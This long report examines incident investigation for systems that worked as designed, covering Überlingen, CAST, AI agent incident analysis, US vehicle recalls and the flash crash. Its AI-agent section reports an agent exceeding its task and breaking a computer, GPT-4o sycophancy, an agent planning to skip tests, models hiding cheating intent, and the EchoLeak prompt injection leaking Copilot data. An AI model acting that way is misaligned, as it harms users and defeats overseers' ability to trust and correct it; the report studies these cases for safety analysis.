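In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The TCAS software could already reverse an instruction if the other aircraft did not respond, but this did not work reliably when both aircraft were descending at almost the same height, as they were over Überlingen. Version 7.1 later corrected this, and the EU required most airliners already in service to have it by December 2015. The new software offers some protection when a crew does not follow TCAS. Neither change lets controllers see TCAS instructions, so they still depend mainly on pilots reporting them by radio.

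### Do these methods find more causes?

CAST is a method for analysing accidents as products of a whole system. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) names it as one of four such methods in wide use, along with HFACS, AcciMap and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. Supporters of CAST offer only thin evidence for their claim that it finds causes which event-chain analysis misses.

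Leveson describes three comparisons, each of a single event. Robert Arnold, in a master's thesis at Lund University, analysed an air traffic incident with both STAMP and the method used by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. He found Eurocontrol's method useful and good for communicating results, but weak on interactions between components. Paul Nelson, also at Lund, used CAST on the crash of Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. He concluded that the official inquiry had defined the causes too narrowly. Margaret Stringfellow compared a STAMP analysis of a drone crash in Arizona with a published HFACS analysis. Hers contained every factor in the HFACS version plus others, such as problems in how the FAA approved drone flights.

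Leveson gives no counts for any of the three, and their designs favour CAST. Nelson and Stringfellow worked on accidents that other people had already analysed, so they were likely to find the same causes and more. None of the three was neutral either. MIT OpenCourseWare identifies Nelson as a Comair pilot, and Stringfellow was an MIT graduate student who helped Leveson with the book. The German investigators of Überlingen found the contradictory rules without using CAST, which also weakens any strong claim for the method.

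Little had changed 15 years later. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, wrote that scientific evaluations of her tools "are beginning". The research she announced is a comparison with HAZOP, which chemical engineers use to look for hazards before an accident. It does not test whether CAST explains accidents better than a chain of events does.

A convincing study would give the same case file to perhaps 40 trained investigators, assign half of them at random to each method, and ask experts who did not know which method had been used to rate the recommendations. It would also measure how far the investigators agreed, because a method that produced longer lists of causes with less agreement might just be producing more guesses. If two investigators each list 20 causes and have 10 in common, they agree on only a third of the 30 causes they named between them.

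Leveson's main complaint about event chains is that the choice of events is subjective. The same complaint applies to CAST, because analysts choose the boundary of the control structure and infer what people believed. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether Skyguide's managers thought a single controller was safe or had never considered the question.

Another objection is that CAST takes too much work. Interviewing everyone from the control room to the regulator takes months, and Leveson accepts that the investigation may produce more recommendations than a report can hold. She offers no procedure for choosing the most important ones, and says that politics will always influence the choice. An organisation with hundreds of minor incidents a year can't do this for each one, but it could reserve CAST for serious events and for minor ones that keep recurring.

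Critics also worry that if the whole system is to blame, nobody is. Leveson rejects the question of who is more to blame, arguing that blame makes people hide problems. Her approach suits a safety investigator, but a regulator has to address an order to someone. A CAST analysis can help the regulator because it records who was responsible for what, though it does not weigh one lapse against another. Courts can still do so, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees over the Überlingen collision.

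*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* offers some support for separating learning from accountability. It found that few reporting systems serve both, and it suggests that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets better cooperation partly because it has no regulatory power.

On this evidence, CAST is a reasonable choice for an as-designed incident, because it gives investigators a way to continue after they have found that every part worked. There is no good evidence yet that it leads to fewer accidents than a careful inquiry without it. Investigators who choose it will tend to recommend changes to the whole system, just as those who use event chains tend to recommend breaking the chain.

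### What an inquiry into an AI agent needs

When an AI agent causes harm, the model is usually the last to act, so an inquiry can end too early at "the model misbehaved", as a crash inquiry can at "pilot error". The EU's plans for incident reports did little to prevent this. The third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asked companies for the "chain of events" and an analysis of root causes. But according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the EU had not described how to do this analysis or what information to use.

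Their own framework, which draws on HFACS and similar methods, has three groups of causes:

- System factors are the same every time the agent runs. They include its training data and the feedback it received in training, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague task, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a misleading web page.
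- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did, which may lie in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of the other two groups. An investigator who finds a cognitive error therefore still has to explain what caused it.

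In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent connected, but then went on to change the computer's system until the machine was unusable. Nobody had attacked it, and the tools worked as designed. The cognitive error was the agent's decision to continue after it had finished the task. The context included a request with no stopping point and access that let the agent alter the system. The scaffolding let it run commands unsupervised. Shlegeris could have changed the request, the access or the scaffolding, but only the developer could have retrained the model.

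System factors can also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but might have caused the problem in combination. This resembles Leveson's component interaction accidents, but here the components were changes to training, and OpenAI had only a hypothesis about how they combined.

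The framework has no separate group for the organisation. A developer's deadlines, the manager who approved an agent's access and the regulator who set no limit appear only through their effects on the system or the context. The upper levels of a CAST control structure would cover these, so an inquiry could use the framework to examine the agent and CAST to examine the people around it.

Either method depends on evidence that an operator can easily lose:

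| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffolding | Which part introduced the problem, and whether anyone had planted an instruction |
| Exact model version, settings and random seeds | Whether they can reproduce the behaviour |
| Change logs for training and scaffolding | Whether a recent update introduced it |
| Permissions, errors and state of each tool | What the agent could do, and what it could see |

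Public sources, including the incident databases built from press reports, rarely contain any of this. Outsiders can lack such information about attacks too. The EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025 allowed hidden text in an email to make Microsoft's Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the published information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway.

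Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. If an incident is discovered two months later, the most useful records may be gone. Keeping everything indefinitely would be costly and bad for privacy, so Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that companies extend when an investigation needs it. They also recommend longer storage for risky uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

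With the right version and settings, investigators can run the event again with one thing changed, which is impossible after an air crash. Because an agent may act differently each time, they have to compare rates. If it exceeds its permissions in 30 of 100 runs with the original instruction, but in 3 of 100 when the instruction includes an explicit limit, the missing limit was probably an important cause. Rare behaviour is much harder to study. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

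Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators will want to read it. During one evaluation, for example, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues, citing research from 2023, caution that such text does not always match the process that produced the action. A 2025 study by OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the intention and cheat anyway.

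A model's explanation after the event is even weaker evidence. The model is writing new text about an old transcript, possibly after an update, and may produce the reason that sounds most plausible. Investigators can use either kind of account to form a hypothesis. If an agent wrote that it deleted a file to free disk space, they can check whether the disk was full, then rerun the task with plenty of space to see whether the agent still deletes the file.

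## Which legal powers apply when a product met its specification

An investigator can recommend changes at any level of a system, but a regulator can order only what the law allows. Many safety laws let regulators act against a "defect", and in American law a product built exactly to specification can still be defective.

### Defects in performance

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety-related defect. Under the vehicle safety act of 1966, defects include those in construction, components and materials, as well as any "defect in performance". Judge Harold Leventhal interpreted that phrase in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*.

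General Motors (GM) fitted a three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks in the 1960s, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. GM blamed owners who overloaded their trucks, often with campers, and argued that a part is not defective if it fails only outside the limits in the owner's manual. A memo by NHTSA's chief counsel, published by the Center for Auto Safety, records that GM agreed the wheels created an unreasonable risk but refused to call them defective. The government submitted affidavits from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, and argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever the cause.

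Leventhal rejected both arguments. He held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as ordinary overloading, but failures from age and wear don't count. For a part meant to last as long as the truck, the government can prove its case by showing a significant number of failures, without explaining what caused them. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the failures came from abuse it could not reasonably have foreseen.

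GM would have found it difficult to show that overloading was unforeseeable. Its own counsel had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 lb, although trucks with the wheels in question were rated at 5,500 to 6,700 lb. But some owners had far exceeded the ratings, so the court sent the case back for a trial on whether such loads were foreseeable.

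*Wheels* was not clearly an as-designed incident, because the government's engineers also thought they had found manufacturing flaws. The decision matters because the government did not have to prove those flaws. It did, however, have broken wheels to show the court. In *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, considered cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked under braking and made them skid. The court called this case "starkly different" because the evidence of failure was circumstantial, and the government lost. Software that works as designed leaves no broken part either, so a regulator needs good logs or a comparison with similar vehicles.

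A defect must also create an unreasonable risk before NHTSA can order a recall. The more dangerous the hazard, the fewer injuries the agency has to predict. In a case about carburettors that could start engine fires, the court accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many. Minor hazards may not justify a recall. NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* ended an investigation of Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them, citing a low demonstrated hazard. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in April 2026 the agency also closed an investigation of 2.59 million Teslas that owners could move by phone. The cars had hit gates and parked vehicles at low speed. In both cases NHTSA said that closing the investigation was not a finding that the vehicles had no defect.

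NHTSA's guidance on automated driving (2016) applies the same principles to software. It counts software, including updates installed after the sale, as motor vehicle equipment. If engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. A system that lets drivers hand over control may also pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't account for distracted drivers who have to take control back. Under ISO 21448, engineers are expected to consider much the same misuse, but NHTSA has the power to order a recall if they don't.

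### Consumer products and civil claims

Under 16 CFR 1115.4, the federal rule on consumer products, a product made exactly to its design and specifications may still be defective if the design puts the public at risk of injury. Not every dangerous product is defective. A knife, for example, has to be sharp to be useful, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission weighs a product's usefulness against its risk. Federal statute allows the Commission to order a company to repair or replace a product or refund its price. It must first offer a hearing, find a substantial product hazard and decide that the order is in the public interest.

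Civil courts also separate design defects from manufacturing defects. FindLaw gives the example of a chair. If a worker forgets to bolt on a leg, the chair has a manufacturing defect, but if it was designed with three legs and tips over too easily, the design may be defective. American courts use two main tests for design defects, and states differ in which they apply:

- Under the consumer expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way.
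- Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which usually means showing that a feasible alternative design would have been safer at a reasonable cost.

The two tests could lead to different results for the infusion pump with the confusing keypad. Patients have no clear expectations about pump keypads, so the first test would not help much. Under the second, a patient's lawyer could point to a pump that prompts the nurse to confirm unusually large doses. If that feature added $20 to the cost of each of 10,000 pumps and prevented two serious injuries, it would cost $100,000 per injury avoided, and a jury might well find that leaving it out was unreasonable.

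### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

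For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged. The monitoring appears to have worked as Tesla specified, but the specification was too weak. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely.

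On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles and reported that 100% of them had the defect. A manufacturing flaw often affects only some of the vehicles in a recall, but these all had the same design. Tesla described the defect as controls whose prominence and scope "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It did not report a cause. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. NHTSA therefore got a recall for foreseeable misuse without defending its theory in court.

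The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers, and suspended Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the update by January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether the update works.

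NHTSA had opened a separate investigation of that question in April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crash count is weak evidence that the update failed. In roughly the year to August 2023, NHTSA assigned 216 crashes to the same three categories, so 20 in just over four months might be an improvement. But cars received the update gradually and crash reports can arrive late, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would need the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the update.

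NHTSA's own test is more worrying. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera obscured, the agency found the update made no difference to when driver warnings began.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 444 vehicles after collisions with a towed pickup truck, in 672 after a collision with a utility pole, and in 1,212 after collisions with gates and chains. These three recalls took place in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts the school bus recall of December 2025 as the fourth in two years.

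All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district had documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. Nobody was injured, but in one case a student was still in the road.

The recall covered more than 3,000 automated driving systems. In an explanation quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo said it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus might therefore calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. That rule makes sense for a city bus trying to pull out, but not for a school bus letting children off. Waymo called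 this a software issue, but by its own account the cars were following a rule it had given them.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, before it filed the recall, but the violations continued. The school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December and had refused to stop operating during school hours (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

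The priority rule was one of several possible causes. After the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation, Waymo said its car had approached at an angle from which the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. According to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), another Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin in January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software update that removed the conflict between the two driving rules would not prevent a mistake by a remote assistant.

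In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The recall therefore did not end the violations, and NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later ones. The update may still have made violations less frequent, because the period after it was about four times as long as the period in which the recalled software was in use. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

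The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child who had come out from between two cars. The child reported minor injuries. If the car braked as designed, NHTSA would have to show that the design created an unreasonable risk, for example by letting the car travel at 17 mph beside a queue of cars near a school.

### The San Francisco power cut

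On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Each request was reasonable, but so many came at once that the remote staff answered late. This resembles what Leveson calls a component interaction accident, though the harm was mainly congestion.

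NHTSA could try to treat the cars' frequent requests for confirmation as a defect, if it could show that they created an unreasonable risk of accidents. But a recall repairs vehicles and equipment, so a licence is a better way to require more remote staff. In California, robotaxi companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. After the power cut, the commission said it was looking into the incident.

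California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a company's driverless permits without finding a malfunction, if the vehicles' performance shows they are not safe for public use. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, 22 days after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so the suspension did not depend on the car's behaviour alone.

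A California law passed in 2024 also lets emergency officials, from July 2026, tell a robotaxi company to keep its fleet out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its cars. In a power cut, this would stop more cars from arriving but might not free a car that was waiting for a remote worker. A maximum response time for remote staff would address that wait more directly.

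### Design-defect claims against chatbot makers

A court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product before it can apply either civil test for design defects. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

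The preliminary ruling only allowed the claims to go forward. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court. They argued that ChatGPT was defectively designed, partly because it tended to agree with users and encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI denied causing the death and cited misuse and breaches of its terms of use, among other defences. The misuse defence resembles GM's argument about overloaded trucks. *Wheels* does not bind a court deciding on damages, but under California product liability law manufacturers must also allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee. OpenAI would therefore need to show more than a breach of its terms.

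A claimant may find it easier to prove that a safer alternative was feasible if the alternative is the same chatbot with an added feature, such as verifying users' ages or ending conversations about self-harm. Experts could run both versions on the same conversations and count how often each gave a dangerous answer. The comparison is much harder if the alternative is a model trained differently, because retraining may make the model safer in these conversations and worse in others. A jury would then have to judge risks and benefits across millions of uses that have little to do with the case.

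### Recalls, standards, licences and guidance

Regulators can choose between several powers, and the table compares four of them.

| Instrument | Speed | What the regulator must show | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | About two months for Waymo's school buses, 28 for Autopilot; years if a manufacturer goes to court | A defect and an unreasonable risk to safety | One manufacturer's products, including those already in use |
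| Binding standard | Usually years | That the standard is practicable, objective and meets a safety need | All manufacturers, but mostly new vehicles |
| Licence condition or suspension | Sometimes weeks, as with Cruise | That the operator breached its permit or is not safe enough | Licensed operators in one jurisdiction, including their staff and procedures |
| Guidance | Less than six months for NHTSA's 2016 document | No breach or defect | The whole industry, but nobody has to comply |

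The speed of a recall depends heavily on whether the manufacturer cooperates. In *Wheels*, the government began investigating in 1968 and still had no final answer in 1975. A 1974 amendment lets the government order provisional warnings to owners while a case continues. Software updates make repairs much faster, and so cheaper for a manufacturer to agree to. But NHTSA could not simply order Waymo to stay off the roads at school hours while it investigated. According to Dykema's *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016), the federal government had identified cease-and-desist powers and approval before deployment as possible additions to its authority.

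Standards give manufacturers the clearest notice of what is required, but they can be out of date when a new kind of product arrives. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and certified that the car met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) to examine, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car. Even full compliance would not protect Tesla from a recall, because NHTSA can act on a defect whether or not a standard covers it.

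### Do recalls make rules without notice?

Manufacturers object that a recall for behaviour that met its specification amounts to making a rule after the event. When an agency proposes a standard, it must publish a draft, invite comments and answer them, and companies then have time to comply. With a recall, a company may learn that its design is unacceptable only after it has sold two million cars. Some commenters on NHTSA's 2016 guidance made the related argument that guidance should not replace rulemaking or performance standards.

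NHTSA replied that it normally writes standards only after a technology has been developed and proven, and that it has to be able to deal with dangers in the meantime. The guidance created no new duties. Under *Wheels*, a manufacturer can refuse to carry out a recall and demand a full trial, where the government has to prove the defect. Foreseeability also gives manufacturers some protection against surprise. GM already knew that owners overloaded their trucks, and Tesla knew that drivers might stop paying attention, which is why Autopilot monitored them.

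Courts take seriously a manufacturer's complaint that it lacked notice of what was required. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a recall of Chrysler cars whose seat belt anchorages had failed a government test, because NHTSA had not made clear how it would carry out the test. But that case concerned an alleged breach of a detailed standard. A defect case depends on how the product performs in use, so a manufacturer can't expect to know the exact test in advance.

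A manufacturer has the right to contest a recall at trial, but doing so risks years of litigation and bad publicity, so it may accept a recall it thinks is wrong. Tesla's recall did not go to trial, so it left other companies with no ruling on how strictly they must monitor drivers. NHTSA's comparison of Autopilot with its competitors shows which design the agency considered an outlier, but not how much monitoring would be enough.

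A recall is still the better tool when a danger is new, confined to one company's design and too serious to wait for a standard. The case for a standard is much stronger when several companies have similar problems. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is three videos, so the allegation may prove wrong. But a standard for driving near schools could apply to both Tesla and Waymo. It could require a robotaxi to stay stopped until a school bus turns off its signals, whether the risk of moving too soon comes from a driving rule, a hidden stop sign or a remote assistant.

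## Choosing the rule: precedents from aviation, financial markets and power grids

When a part breaks, a regulator can order a better one, but an as-designed incident leaves no broken part to replace. Regulators have tried three other kinds of remedy. Aviation authorities required a safeguard, a device that warns pilots about terrain regardless of how the aircraft got there. American market regulators limited the whole system by capping how far a share price may move within a few minutes. Grid regulators changed the performance standard, which sets out what a power plant must do during a disturbance.

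### Terrain warnings

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington's Dulles airport, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only nearer the airport. The controller assumed that keeping clear of the hills was the crew's job. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had descended too early, and that unclear procedures had led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other.

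Before the end of the month, the FAA ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with a ground proximity warning system within about a year. The system uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above whatever is directly below it. A computer sounds an alarm if that height is shrinking too fast, if the aircraft is sinking too quickly, or if it is close to the ground without its wheels and flaps set for landing. The alarm does not depend on why the aircraft is in that position, so the same system protects against a misread chart, a misunderstood clearance and a wrong entry in the navigation computer.

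A ground-proximity alarm that relies on a downward-pointing altimeter gives little notice of a steep mountain ahead. In the Cali accident of 1995, which killed 159 people, the alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew pulled up and added power but left the speed brakes extended, which reduced the climb. Later systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn the crew up to about a minute ahead. In March 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring them on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. The rule applied to new aircraft from March 2002 and to existing ones from March 2005, more than nine years after Cali. Some large American airlines had started fitting the systems voluntarily before the rule.

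Airbus's accident statistics show that the worldwide rate of fatal crashes of airworthy aircraft into terrain has fallen by well over half since the late 1990s. The warning systems don't account for the whole fall, because other things changed at the same time. After TWA 514, the FAA made pilots hold their last assigned altitude until they reached a published section of the approach, and controllers gained software that alerts them when an aircraft is too low. In the 1990s and 2000s, airlines also gained satellite navigation, moving maps in the cockpit and special training. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which promoted many of these measures, says its work helped cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but that figure covers all types of accident and dozens of measures.

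The effects are easier to separate in individual accidents than in the totals. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing 45 people. The terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds before impact, and investigators found in a simulator that the crew could still have avoided the crash 24 seconds after the warning began. The captain switched the system off because he thought its terrain database was wrong. A better device would have given the crew at Cali more time, but the crew at Mount Salak already had enough. Crews therefore need training and a rule about when they must obey a warning, as the collision at Überlingen also showed.

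### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the main indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon, and then fell another 5–6% in minutes.

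The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

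A volume rule is normally a cautious way to sell, because the program sells little when few people are trading and so avoids pushing the price down. The rule is based on the assumption that high volume means there are many buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. They bought the fund's contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, but their net purchases were only about 200. The program counted all of these trades as volume and, as CNNMoney (2010) described, responded by sending more sell orders.

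A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in total as traders pass it on. If last minute's volume was *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* contracts this minute, and total volume is *B* + 0.09*mV*. If *m* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*. If *m* is above about 11, volume keeps growing, and the program sells faster each minute until it runs out of contracts or something else stops it. The real market was far more complicated, but the threshold shows why a rule that works on ordinary days can fail suddenly.

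Buy orders for E-mini contracts meanwhile almost disappeared. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by a senior member of the SEC's staff, put the total across all prices at about 100,000 contracts in the morning, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Orders close to the current price stayed steady until late in the afternoon, so anyone watching only those would have missed most of the decline.

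At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The contract had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The worst disruption in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and many chose to stay out of the market. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36%. A minute before the low, $25 million would have bought the shares on sale at a 23% discount, but nobody bought them.

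*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes earlier work reporting that Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Dealers were required to quote some price, so they had posted placeholders, known as stub quotes, at extreme prices they did not expect anyone to accept. When the serious orders disappeared, only the stub quotes were left to trade against.

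The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The SEC counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. If an investor's automatic order had sold shares at a loss of 59%, the exchanges did not cancel the sale.

Most of this fits the idea of an as-designed incident. The fund's program followed its rule, and its sales made up less than 9% of the trading volume while it ran. The trading firms' pauses protected them, and investors' automatic sell orders triggered as intended. Together, these actions caused a crash that nobody had programmed.

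### High-frequency traders and the spoofer

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues, using records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade, concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price is about to fall, high-frequency traders sell to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders can. This speeds up price changes by milliseconds in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buyers and leaves slower dealers with losses. Those dealers then have a reason to hold fewer contracts, so they absorb less selling the next time.

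The last step of that argument is the weakest. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure the cost to dealers directly, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out. Berman's figures for the stock market are consistent with theirs. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40–50% of the dollar volume on 6 May, about their usual share, and roughly half of their orders took other traders' offers instead of supplying new ones. So these firms did not start the wave of selling, but they also did not steady the market in the way their defenders say they do.

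The account of the crash changed again almost five years later, in April 2015, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders and kept them at least three price steps away from the best offer as the market moved, so that nobody would accept them.

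In 2016 Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on 6 May 2010 his main program's orders made up 20–29% of all visible E-mini sell orders, and that he modified them more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts through them. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a few minutes before the market reached its low.

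Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which is not quite an admission that he caused the crash. Before he pleaded guilty, Aldrich and colleagues had tested whether he did, using every recorded order in the E-mini. They found that imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao placed his orders, had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and found the regulators' original explanation sufficient. They conceded that some trading programs might have tracked those distant orders and stopped trading because of them, which nobody can now rule out.

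On this evidence, the crash was probably still an as-designed incident, even though Sarao was deliberately manipulating the market at the time. He wanted small price movements that he could profit from repeatedly, and a trader who relies on an orderly market has little reason to want a crash. His case is still awkward for investigators because the 2010 report did not mention him. Spoofing warranted prosecution, and he was prosecuted, but the limits on price movements that regulators had adopted in the meantime were useful whether or not his orders contributed to the crash.

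### Pauses and price bands

Regulators began designing new rules before the investigation into the crash had finished. On 20 May 2010, two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair told Congress that her agency and the exchanges were working on limits for individual shares. The SEC approved the first version on 10 June, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. If a share moved 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it. This fixed the problem Berman had compared to a stadium, because all the exchanges now paused together. The SEC separately banned stub quotes later that year.

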